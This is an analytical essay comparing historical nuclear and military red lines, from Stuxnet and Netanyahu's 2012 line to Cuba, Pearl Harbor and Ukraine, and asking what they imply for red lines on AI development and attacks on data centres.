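Iran's adversaries have tried almost every approach to stopping its nuclear programme, beginning with sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the Stuxnet worm disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. No threat or demand preceded the attack. Iran replaced the machines within months and did not retaliate militarily, though American officials later blamed it for cyberattacks on American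 banks.

On 27 September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not finish the stage of enrichment that would give it enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs need, and a centrifuge plant raises that share to about 4% for power stations or about 90% for bombs. The Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line?* (2013) explains that the early stages are the hardest, so roughly nine-tenths of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20%.

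"Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," said Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York*. He predicted that Iran would back down if it faced a clear red line. He wanted the line drawn at uranium enrichment because enrichment requires thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which Israel could see and bomb. Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which might never be found. Supporters of a limit on data centres make the same argument about AI, because data centres are large and visible while the dangerous activity is hard to see.

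The line was less precise than the drawing suggested, because Netanyahu named no quantity. BICOM, a British group that promotes ties with Israel, put the amount at about 225 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, and the Belfer Center put it at 250 kg. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) mentioned unconfirmed reports of 240 kg, but said 200 kg might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges.

At the time of the speech, Iran held about 90 kg and was adding about 15 kg a month. At that rate it would have passed 225 kg by early summer 2013. But in May 2013 it held only 182 kg and had taken three months to add the last 15 kg, according to *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013). It had produced 324 kg in total, more than any version of the line allowed, but it had converted the other 142 kg from gas into uranium oxide, a powder for making reactor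 fuel, and centrifuges can only enrich the gas.

A senior Israeli official concluded that Iran had "internalized our red line". *The Thin Red Line* (Makovsky and Tudin, 2013) contrasts this with the view of Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, that Iran had found a way around the line. Heinonen thought Iran could turn its uranium oxide back into gas within a week, perhaps without anyone noticing.

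Davenport and colleagues thought that inspectors probably would notice, and that Iran might lose as much as 60% of the material. With that loss, Iran would have recovered about 57 kg of the 142 kg and had 239 kg of gas, just short of the 240 kg line. With no losses, it would have had 324 kg. So whether Iran was a week's work from crossing the line depended on how efficiently it could carry out a chemical process that it had never done on that scale.

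Israelis disagreed about whether Iran had already crossed Netanyahu's red line. In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that it had. Days later Netanyahu said that Iran "has yet to cross the red line", as The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line* reported. He had good reason to interpret the line generously, because otherwise he would have had to attack or admit to bluffing.

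Netanyahu's red line probably had some effect, though it is hard to say how much. Iran had started converting uranium before the speech, but newspapers had already reported that Israel had such a line. Iran was also under severe sanctions and needed fuel for a reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes.

### Iran: from agreement to war

Complying brought Iran some benefits. In November 2013 it signed an interim agreement with six powers, promising to get rid of its stockpile of 20% enriched uranium within six months in exchange for limited sanctions relief. Netanyahu called the agreement a "historic mistake", although it required Iran to move further back from his red line.

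A fuller agreement followed in 2015, with many exact limits that inspectors checked. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* records that in February 2016 inspectors found Iran with 130.9 tonnes of heavy water, above the limit of 130. Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad and nobody threatened war. When both sides can measure a breach and have a routine way of correcting it, a precise limit need not force anyone to choose between fighting and losing face.

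In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them. Sabotage meant to slow the programme then gave Iran an occasion to accelerate it. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet.

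The red lines that the United States and Israel set for Iran kept changing. Hymans and Gratias pointed out that President Obama's line was an Iranian weapon, while Netanyahu's was the capability to make one. Brewer and Miller recall in *A Redline for Iran?* that an American envoy under President Biden said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". By 2022 Iran had produced several times the amount of enriched uranium that Netanyahu had forbidden in 2012, and Israelis were warning it not to enrich above 60%. The following year the top American general told the Senate that Iran must not have a "fielded" nuclear weapon. JINSA, a hawkish Washington think tank, complained that the word "fielded" would let Iran fully assemble a bomb without crossing the American line.

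*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) describes red lines that Iran also drew. In April 2024, while Iran was waiting for Israel to retaliate for an Iranian missile attack, the general in charge of defending Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran reconsider its policy against building a bomb. Other officials put the line at an attack on Iranian soil or a threat to the state's existence. Israel struck Iranian territory in April and much more heavily in October. Iran did not build a bomb, and its officials made fewer threats that autumn, when the danger was greater.

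Brewer concludes that Iran's leaders had realised their threats were more likely to invite an attack than to prevent one. They secretly stepped up research that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon, and American and Israeli intelligence found out. By then Iran's ability to build a bomb was credible, but it would have struggled to convince anyone that it wouldn't build one. Brewer thinks this made Israel more willing to attack.

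On 13 June 2025, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. The United States joined in on 22 June. Netanyahu said Iran had gone far beyond his red line and had taken "steps to weaponise" its uranium, according to The Irish Times (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* noted that American intelligence agencies had consistently judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

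Iran had crossed Netanyahu's 2012 red line years before Israel attacked in 2025, so the crossing doesn't explain the timing. By 2025, Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally, and destroyed Iran's best air defences. Iran was also closer to a weapon, and a new American president was willing to let Israel attack. The line gave Netanyahu a justification, but opportunity seems to have had more to do with the timing.

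A much larger war began on 28 February 2026. Brewer writes that the United States and Israel now aimed to overthrow the Iranian government and destroy its conventional forces. Iran had answered earlier attacks cautiously, but this time it struck American bases and energy facilities around the Gulf, as well as Amazon's data centres, and took control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In his 2012 speech, Netanyahu had cited the strait as proof that red lines work with Iran, which had threatened to close it and then backed off after an American warning, but that warning worked only while Iran's leaders had something to lose by ignoring it.

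### What remains of Iran's programme

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, except for a new one at Isfahan that Iran had declared to the IAEA the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

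Nobody outside Iran can account for its enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on the day Israel attacked, but it cannot establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (October 2026). The agency usually counts about 42 kg as enough for one bomb, so the original stockpile would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. Brewer writes that in June 2025 much of it lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

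The new war brought more attacks on nuclear sites, and inspectors still could not enter the important ones in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have demanded that Iran let inspectors back in (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

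It is unclear whether the attacks made an Iranian bomb less likely. Iran has lost most of the machinery it would need, and there is no public evidence that it has built a weapon. But Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that bombing a country able to enrich its own uranium could make it more determined, push the work into secrecy and give outsiders a false sense of security. In April 2026 Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization" unless it met his demands. Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026) argue in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* that any country facing such a threat would want nuclear weapons.

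For a government considering an attack on AI facilities, losing information about the rival's programme matters at least as much as the damage. Before June 2025, inspectors could state the size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, but seventeen months and two bombing campaigns later they couldn't say whether it was still in the same city.

### The five answers side by side

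| Case | Public line? | Precise? | Threat believed? | Gain from complying? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Only after the raid | No | None made in public | None on offer | No war with Israel; covert weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | General doctrine only | No | Apparently not | None on offer | No war; Syria did not rebuild |
| China, 1963–64 | No | No | None made | None on offer | Chinese test; no war |
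| China, 1969 | Hints | No | Yes, after some months | Yes: talks, no attack | Alert, then calm; programme continued |
| North Korea, 1994 | Partly | Fairly | Probably | Yes, until 2002 | Eight-year freeze; bomb test in 2006 |
| Iran, 2012–18 | Yes | Less than it looked | Probably, in part | Yes, until 2018 | Two agreements; no war |
| Iran, 2019–26 | Yes, but shifting | No | Not enough to stop it | Little | Two wars; inspectors shut out |

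The fourth question, whether the target got something in return, seems to matter most. All three targets that changed course did, whether the threat was a line drawn on a diagram or a remark over lunch. The freeze in North Korea and the limits in Iran broke down along with the deals behind them. The precision of the threat made less difference than either side of the argument about red lines would predict.

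Seven episodes are too few to prove this, and some involve the same countries and even the same prime minister. Governments that had already decided to give way may also have obtained rewards more easily. The table shows more clearly that both attacks on Iran's large, dispersed programme led to war between attacker and target, while neither surprise attack on a single reactor did.

### When states attack

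In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested statistically why states attack nuclear programmes, using every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states are more likely to do either when they have fought the other country before, when its government is highly autocratic, and when the two have very different foreign policy interests.

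The estimated effect of past fighting is large but uncertain. Its coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers reproduced both figures with the original data and code. If the model is a logit, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, one more unit of conflict multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17 (e^2.845), with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to more than 100. An interval this wide is expected with so few attacks to study.

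An earlier version of the study concluded, more surprisingly, that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that states will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would be dangerous enough. But in Fuhrmann's own survey of the cases, India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. Perhaps these fears stop governments from attacking but not from considering an attack, and the study counts both.

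The findings are mixed when applied to AI. China is autocratic and has very different interests from the United States, but the two last fought each other in Korea in 1953. Fuhrmann also notes that every state that was attacked when it had no nuclear weapons was undemocratic, which might reassure Americans if the pattern held for AI. The study cannot show whether a declared line makes an attack more or less likely, because it does not compare public threats with private ones. It also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons.

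Altman and Miller's 2017 article on where to draw nonproliferation lines relies on historical cases more than statistics. It looks for four weaknesses that a rival can exploit, and nuclear history has many examples. In the 1960s Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but by "introduce" Israel turned out to mean test or announce. In 1984 President Reagan told Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5%. Pakistan exceeded that limit, but American aid continued until 1990 because Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

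Even a red line against starting a weapons programme is hard to apply. Altman and Miller compare two standard lists of countries that have sought the bomb. One classes Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having only explored the idea, while the other classes them as having actively pursued it. The lists also differ on Yugoslavia. If historians with decades of hindsight and open archives can't agree on who had a weapons programme, an intelligence agency will struggle to tell which laboratory has automated its research.

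### Why AI is different

Most of the countries in these cases had no nuclear weapons, so an attacker did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. The main exception was China, which had a small arsenal in 1969, and the Soviet Union did not attack it. Fuhrmann mentions one attack on the nuclear facilities of a country believed to have the bomb. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during a war it was already losing, and missed by a long way. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would have no real precedent.

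Nuclear programmes are also much easier to measure than AI development. Physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs to within a fairly narrow range, and inspectors can weigh the gas and test how enriched it is. Even so, governments and experts argued over whether the relevant amount was 200 kg or 250 kg, and whether it referred to gas or oxide. AI has no equivalent quantity, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, as if the uranium needed for a bomb fell by half every year.

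Iran could also stay near the threshold for years, a strategy known as hedging. It did so for two decades after 2003, and negotiators used the time to reach agreements. Brewer points out that the nuclear threshold has no agreed definition, but a stock of uranium stays as it is until somebody enriches it further. A laboratory that automated its research might not be able to pause at a similar point, because the research would keep improving the system unless someone stopped it.

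Israel had to destroy only one building in each of its strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's reactor in 2007. Iran had several important sites, which is one reason Fuhrmann thought, long before 2025, that an attack there was less likely to work. A leading AI power would have dozens of such sites, and the people who design its models could work almost anywhere. Advanced chip factories are more like Osirak, because there are so few of them.

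AI data centres also differ from nuclear sites in who owns them. Osirak and Bushehr, the power station Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s, were officially civilian, but governments owned them and few other people depended on them. Most large AI data centres belong to companies, which rent them out to hospitals, banks and foreign customers who have nothing to do with superintelligence. An attack would harm far more bystanders than the eleven people who died at Osirak. Whether a red line held would also depend on the owners. Iran's government could order its plants not to enrich uranium beyond 20%, but an American president who promised Beijing to hold back AI research would need several competing companies to obey.

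## Declared and undeclared lines in other crises

People who argue about red lines often take their examples from crises that had little to do with nuclear programmes. Supporters of clear lines cite the Korean War, which began months after an American official seemed to say the United States would not defend South Korea. Pearl Harbor is the example used by people who think threats provoke attacks. The five questions asked about the nuclear cases also apply to these crises.

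### South Korea, 1950

On 12 January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the National Press Club that the United States had a "defensive perimeter" running from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines (Acheson 1950, *Crisis in Asia*). He said the United States would not tolerate an attack on the Philippines, but that victims of an attack in other parts of the Pacific would have to rely first on their own resistance and then on "the commitments of the entire civilized world" under the UN Charter. South Korea was outside the perimeter, and North Korea invaded it on 25 June.

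During the 1952 presidential campaign, Dwight Eisenhower blamed Acheson for the Korean War. Acheson replied that Australia and New Zealand were outside the perimeter too, and nobody had attacked them. CFR's *Did Dean Acheson Unintentionally Encourage the Start of the Korean War?* (2026) lists other reasons for the Communist governments to doubt that the United States would fight. General Douglas MacArthur had described much the same perimeter in March 1949, American troops had been leaving South Korea, and the House of Representatives rejected an aid bill for the country soon after Acheson spoke.

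Soviet documents suggest that the speech mattered less than Acheson's critics thought. According to *Stalin’s Korean U-Turn* (2018), by the end of 1949 Stalin had turned down 48 requests from the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, for permission to invade, partly because he expected the Americans to intervene. He agreed in April 1950. *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) found only one released Soviet record of Communist leaders discussing the speech, and that conversation was about China. Kim Il Sung apparently thought Acheson had put South Korea inside the perimeter. Matray concludes that the speech had no perceptible effect. However, a former Soviet official told other historians that Stalin studied it carefully and that it influenced him.

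Stalin told Kim Il Sung in April that he had changed his mind because the Americans had not fought to save China from communism, the Soviet Union now had an atomic bomb, and information from the United States suggested that the mood there was against interfering. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed for American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead*, thinks this information was intelligence about actual American policy. She also thinks Stalin would never have approved the invasion if Washington had made clear that it would defend South Korea.

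In January 1950 Washington could not honestly have declared that it would defend South Korea, because it had no plan to do so. President Truman decided to fight only after the invasion. Stalin's spies seem to have read American policy correctly, but he was still wrong about what the Americans would do. A declaration could not have corrected his mistake, because the Americans did not yet know that they would fight.

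### China's warning, October 1950

By the end of September 1950, American-led forces had beaten back the invasion and were about to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said publicly that China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour, according to China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950). China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so Zhou called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, in the early hours of 3 October and gave him a warning to pass on.

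China's warning became more precise on its way to Washington. In the Chinese record, reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that China would take charge of the matter if American troops crossed the parallel, but he did not say how. Two days later, in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, acting secretary of state James Webb (1950) told American embassies that China would send troops if American forces crossed, but not if only South Koreans did.

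Zhou had also left very little time. Panikkar pointed out that American troops might cross within twelve hours, while his government would need about eighteen to receive his telegram and act on it. Zhou answered that this was the Americans' affair.

Most American officials didn't believe China's warning. The ambassador in Moscow, Alan Kirk (1950), had already cabled that the Chinese were probably bluffing, though he advised caution. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) shows that officials grew more worried during September and early October, and that a few people in the State Department took the threats seriously. But most assumed that Chinese leaders would weigh the consequences of intervening as Americans would, and many thought that China had missed its best chance to intervene. American troops crossed the 38th parallel, and Chinese troops entered Korea later in October.

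Chinese and Russian archives cast doubt on whether China's threat to intervene was sincere. Donggil Kim's *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2018) shows that Mao wanted to send troops in July and August, whether or not the Americans crossed the parallel. Yet on 3 October, the day of Zhou's warning, Mao told Moscow and Pyongyang that China would not send troops. He repeated this on 12 October, after Stalin had failed to provide promised air cover. The next day the Chinese leadership reversed the decision. According to Kim, it hoped that the Americans would halt halfway up North Korea once Chinese troops arrived, so that China could keep the rest without a fight.

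The officials who thought China was bluffing on 3 October had some reason to think so, but ten days later they were disastrously wrong. Even perfect intelligence about a rival's intentions can be out of date by the time a laboratory crosses a red line or a bomber takes off.

China might have stayed out of the war if UN forces had stopped at the 38th parallel. Almost all Western historians thought so until Chinese documents began to appear in the 1980s. Mao's hesitation in October 1950 gives that view some support, but his eagerness in August counts against it.

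### Cuba, 1962

Kennedy declared his line on Soviet missiles in Cuba after Khrushchev had already decided to send them. On 4 September 1962 he said that there was no evidence of ground-to-ground missiles or other significant offensive weapons on the island. "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise," he added (*Statement on Cuba*, reprinted by Teaching American History). He repeated the warning on 13 September. He was also speaking to a domestic audience. Republican senators were alleging that the missiles had already arrived, and *Tuesday, September 4, 1962* says he wanted to take back control of the story.

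Khrushchev had decided in May to send missiles to Cuba, and the first ones arrived within days of Kennedy's first statement warning against them. Kennedy didn't know this, and was asking Khrushchev to reverse a decision, which is much harder than deterring one. Historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev responded immediately by adding short-range nuclear weapons to the shipments.

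Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later said that the president drew the line where he believed the Soviets were not and would not be. Sorensen suggested that if Kennedy had known forty missiles were on their way to Cuba, he might have drawn it at a hundred. A government could make the same mistake if it drew a line at fully automated AI research because it was confident that its rival was years away.

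Once American spy planes had photographed the missiles, Kennedy regretted his September warnings. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers on 16 October, in a meeting he secretly recorded. He thought doing nothing after such warnings would encourage the Soviets to go further. In his television address on 22 October, which the European archive CVCE has published, he listed the warnings among the things Moscow had defied. Kennedy had other strong reasons to object to the missiles, but his remarks are unusually direct evidence that a leader felt bound by a line he wished he hadn't drawn.

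The Cuban missile crisis ended after the United States made a public demand and a private concession. It blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. On 27 October, Khrushchev publicly asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey in return. The White House (1962) replied that no sensible negotiations could begin until the threat from Cuba was removed. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone in four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw his missiles.

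Americans heard about Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba but not about his secret offer to remove US missiles from Turkey, so for years many of them believed that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down. The secret offer may not have changed the outcome, since Fursenko and Naftali think Khrushchev had decided to give way before he heard about it. But it gave him something to show his colleagues, and Kennedy was willing to make that concession to avoid using force to uphold his red line.

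### Japan, 1941

In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japan could no longer pay for American oil, which made up about four-fifths of its supply, and its reserves would last two years at most. In August Roosevelt privately warned the Japanese ambassador that further conquests would force the United States to take whatever steps it thought necessary, but he did not say what they were. In November the United States asked Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and soon invaded the Dutch colonies that had the oil it needed.

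An embargo differs from a red line because the punishment has already begun. Roosevelt was using the embargo to compel Japan to give up conquests it had spent four years fighting for. The embargo may have been harsher than he intended. The historian Jonathan Utley argues that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but that officials, including Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, blocked the payments. Other historians think Roosevelt knew what was happening.

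A shifting balance of power explains Japan's attack better than fear of an American strike. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to 30% by 1944, because the United States was building so many ships. The embargo sped up this decline. Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told his colleagues in October that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. In the model of preventive war, Japan's chance of winning was falling quickly, because waiting would leave it with less oil and a relatively weaker fleet.

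In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), Scott Sagan argues that Japan's leaders were not irrational. They knew they would probably lose a long war, but they saw the alternative as slow surrender. They might have got their oil back by leaving China, but they faced a severe assurance problem because they doubted that the Americans would then stop making demands.

A public American promise to defend the Dutch colonies would mostly have confirmed what Japanese planners already believed. Roosevelt never made one, but the planners largely assumed that he would defend the colonies, which is why they attacked the American fleet before seizing their oil.

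Pearl Harbor is therefore better evidence against depriving a rival's programme of what it needs than against declaring a red line. If the United States cut China off from every advanced chip and destroyed the factories that could replace them, Beijing might see its position much as Tokyo did in 1941. Present export controls are milder, since China can still buy some chips and make others.

### The Straits of Tiran, 1967

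Israel's red line at the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to its southern port of Eilat, was public, precise and ten years old when Egypt crossed it. Israel had captured the Egyptian side of the straits in the 1956 war. When it agreed to withdraw, its foreign minister, Golda Meir, called freedom of navigation there a vital national interest and said Israel would regard armed interference with its ships as an attack entitling it to defend itself (*Statement in the U.N. General Assembly by Israeli Foreign Minister Golda Meir*, 1957).

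In May 1967 the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his army into the Sinai, told the UN peacekeepers to leave, and announced on the night of 22 May that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships.

Anwar Sadat, who later succeeded Nasser, wrote in his memoirs that Nasser told colleagues the troops in Sinai had made the chance of war fifty-fifty and that closing the straits would make war certain. Nasser's army chief assured him that the army was ready. If Sadat remembered correctly, Egypt knew where the line was, believed the threat and crossed it anyway. That is a problem for the argument for clarity, which says that a rival who believes the threat will stop. But a threat of war deters only a government that expects to lose by fighting, and Nasser's generals had told him that Egypt could cope. He would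 also have lost prestige by reopening the straits, and Israel offered him nothing for doing so.

Israel did not attack at once. The United States asked it to wait while Washington tried, without success, to organise an international fleet to sail through the straits. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, so its economy could not run normally while they waited at the border. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

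Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran gave Israel its legal case for war and made it hard for any Israeli government to do nothing. But if crossing Israel's red line had been enough to start the war, Israel could have attacked in May. Israel's fear of an attack and its worsening military position explain the timing better. Whether that fear was realistic is still disputed. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet in June 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that "we decided to attack him." At the United Nations General Assembly's emergency session after the war, the Soviet Union treated Israel as the aggressor.

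Critics of red lines worry mainly that the threatened country will strike first, but in 1967 it was Israel, the country that had drawn the line, that did. Nasser expected an Israeli attack and chose not to strike first, partly so that the world would not blame Egypt. He lost most of his air force in a morning. Any government that has studied that war would hesitate to wait for an attack as he did.

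### Syria, 2012–13

On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Obama about Syria's chemical weapons. A month earlier, according to the Arms Control Association, a Syrian spokesman had seemed to confirm for the first time that the country had them. Obama replied that "a red line for us is we start seeing a whole bunch" of the weapons moving around or being used, and that this would "change my calculus" (transcript, Atlantic Council 2012). He did not say how many weapons would cross the line or what he would do if it were crossed.

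Others soon made the line more definite than Obama had. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) described it as a red line for American military intervention. The following April, the White House told two senators that the line was the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorists, omitting Obama's qualifier "whole bunch".

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, tested the line gradually. By June 2013 the American government had concluded that his forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and it promised the rebels more help in response. On 21 August a much larger attack near Damascus killed "well over 1,000 people, including hundreds of children", as Obama said in CNN's *President Obama Remarks at Photo Op with Baltic Presidents* (2013). Obama prepared to bomb Syria, then decided to ask Congress for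 approval first. Most Americans polled opposed a strike, and he looked likely to lose the vote.

Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty banning them and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in return the United States called off the strike. Missiles could not have destroyed nearly as much without spreading poison. The red line failed as deterrence, since Assad had already gassed his own people, but it worked rather well as compellence. Still, Assad had not given up everything. International investigators later found that his forces had used sarin again in 2017, and President Trump bombed Syria that year and the next.

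Critics say that Obama's retreat damaged American credibility and encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later, though no Russian document shows this. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in earlier crises judged threats mainly by their opponent's current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. The episode also complicates the research on audience costs, because the public that was supposed to punish Obama for backing down had not wanted him to attack.

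### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that any country that interfered would suffer consequences it had never seen in its history. He did not define interference. Western governments went on to send Ukraine Javelin anti-tank missiles, HIMARS rocket launchers, Patriot air defences, F-16 fighters and long-range ATACMS missiles. The Cipher Brief's *Are Putin's Red Lines Real Threats or Hollow Bluffs?* says that these governments hesitated each time but eventually sent the weapons, and that Russia did not retaliate. Russia did respond in November 2024, after the United States let Ukraine fire ATACMS missiles into Russia. It loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but did not attack a NATO country.

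Donors tested the warnings gradually, in what The Insider describes as a strategy of small steps, each too minor to be worth a nuclear war. Critics of precise red lines on AI worry about this same method, but the lines here were vague and did not prevent it.

Russia's warnings still gained it time. Allison (2025) argues in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* that some restraint was reasonable, given how new the dangers were, but that American policy was overcautious from early 2023 and that this did Ukraine serious harm. NATO governments also did not openly send troops to fight in the first three years of the war. In September 2025 Putin warned that foreign troops in Ukraine would be legitimate targets (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Pole position*, 2025). The same article criticized the West for having no clear red lines of its own.

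Experts disagree about what the unpunished crossings prove. PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn* sorts their opinions on a scale from "light pink" to "dark red". Those at the dark end think the West could cross a real Russian line without noticing. The Quincy Institute's *The Coming Russian Escalation With the West* argues that the lines depend on Putin's personal judgement and can move, so an action he tolerates now could start a war later.

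Russia did not attack NATO over any of the five weapons deliveries, but this is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each delivery had carried a one-in-ten chance of an attack, the chance of getting through all five without one would still have been 59% (0.9⁵). The lack of an attack is consistent with Putin bluffing, but it was also the most likely outcome if each delivery carried a risk of that size.

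Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine a failure of Western deterrence, though perhaps an unavoidable one, but counts it as a success that nobody has used nuclear weapons.

### Comparing the crises

| Case | Public line? | Precise? | Threat believed? | Gain from complying? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1950 | Yes, but it left South Korea out | Only for the places it named | No threat covered South Korea | None on offer | North Korea invaded; the United States fought |
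| China's warning, 1950 | Yes, with details in private | More so in Washington's version than in Zhou's | Mostly not | Possibly no war with China | China entered the war |
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes, after the Soviet decision | Fairly | Not in September; yes in October | Yes: no invasion, missiles out of Turkey | Soviet missiles left |
| Japan, 1941 | Public embargo, private warning | No | Yes | Oil, but only for leaving China | Japan struck first |
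| Straits of Tiran, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Sadat is right | None on offer | Israel struck first |
| Syria, 2012–13 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes: no strike | Partial disarmament; later gas attacks |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Yes | No | Partly, and less each time | Less risk of a wider war | Late deliveries; no attack on NATO |

A line's precision predicts little about the outcome in these cases, since the most precise line in the table ended in a war and one of the vaguest ended in a disarmament deal. The Soviet Union and Syria, the two countries that gave up weapons, both got something in return, as did the countries that changed course over their nuclear programmes. Japan and Egypt saw no acceptable way to comply.

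It would be easy to read too much into seven famous crises, though. They are famous mostly because something went wrong.

### Why the cases cannot settle the argument

Successful threats are usually hard to identify in the historical record. If a declared line kept a government from ever considering an invasion, there would be no crisis and probably no documents, but the same would be true if the government had never wanted to invade.

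Leaders also tend to declare lines when they are already worried. In an invented example, 100 disputes are dangerous and 100 are mild. Without a declared line, 40% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the mild ones end in war. Declaring a line halves the risk of war in both kinds. Leaders declare lines in 90 of the dangerous disputes but only 10 of the mild ones.

| | Disputes | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Line declared | 90 dangerous, 10 mild | 90 × 20% + 10 × 2% ≈ 18 |
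| No line declared | 10 dangerous, 90 mild | 10 × 40% + 90 × 4% ≈ 8 |

A historian who simply counted would find that war was more than twice as common after a declared line, and might conclude that lines cause wars, although every one of them halved the risk. (Doctors have a similar problem, because patients in intensive care die more often than patients who stay at home.)

The bias can also run the other way. If other presidents draw lines where they expect no trouble, as Sorensen said Kennedy did, most of those lines will hold without having deterred anybody. But Fearon points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) that rivals choose which threats to challenge and avoid the ones they find most convincing. The threats tested in a crisis are therefore disproportionately the doubtful ones, and studying only those makes threats in general look weaker than they are.

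Experts do not always agree on which crises count as attempts at deterrence. In the 1980s Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a list of cases in which one state had tried to deter an attack on another, and used it to calculate what made deterrence succeed. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the list in 1990 and rejected most of the cases. In many, they found no evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack, or that the supposed defender had tried to prevent it.

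According to The Diplomat's *The Use and Misuse of History* (2023), it is hard to credit a threat with changing a government's mind without knowing how that government reached its decision. Eisenhower's officials later said that hints about nuclear weapons had helped end the Korean War in 1953. But Stalin had died that March, and his successors had their own reasons for wanting the war to end.

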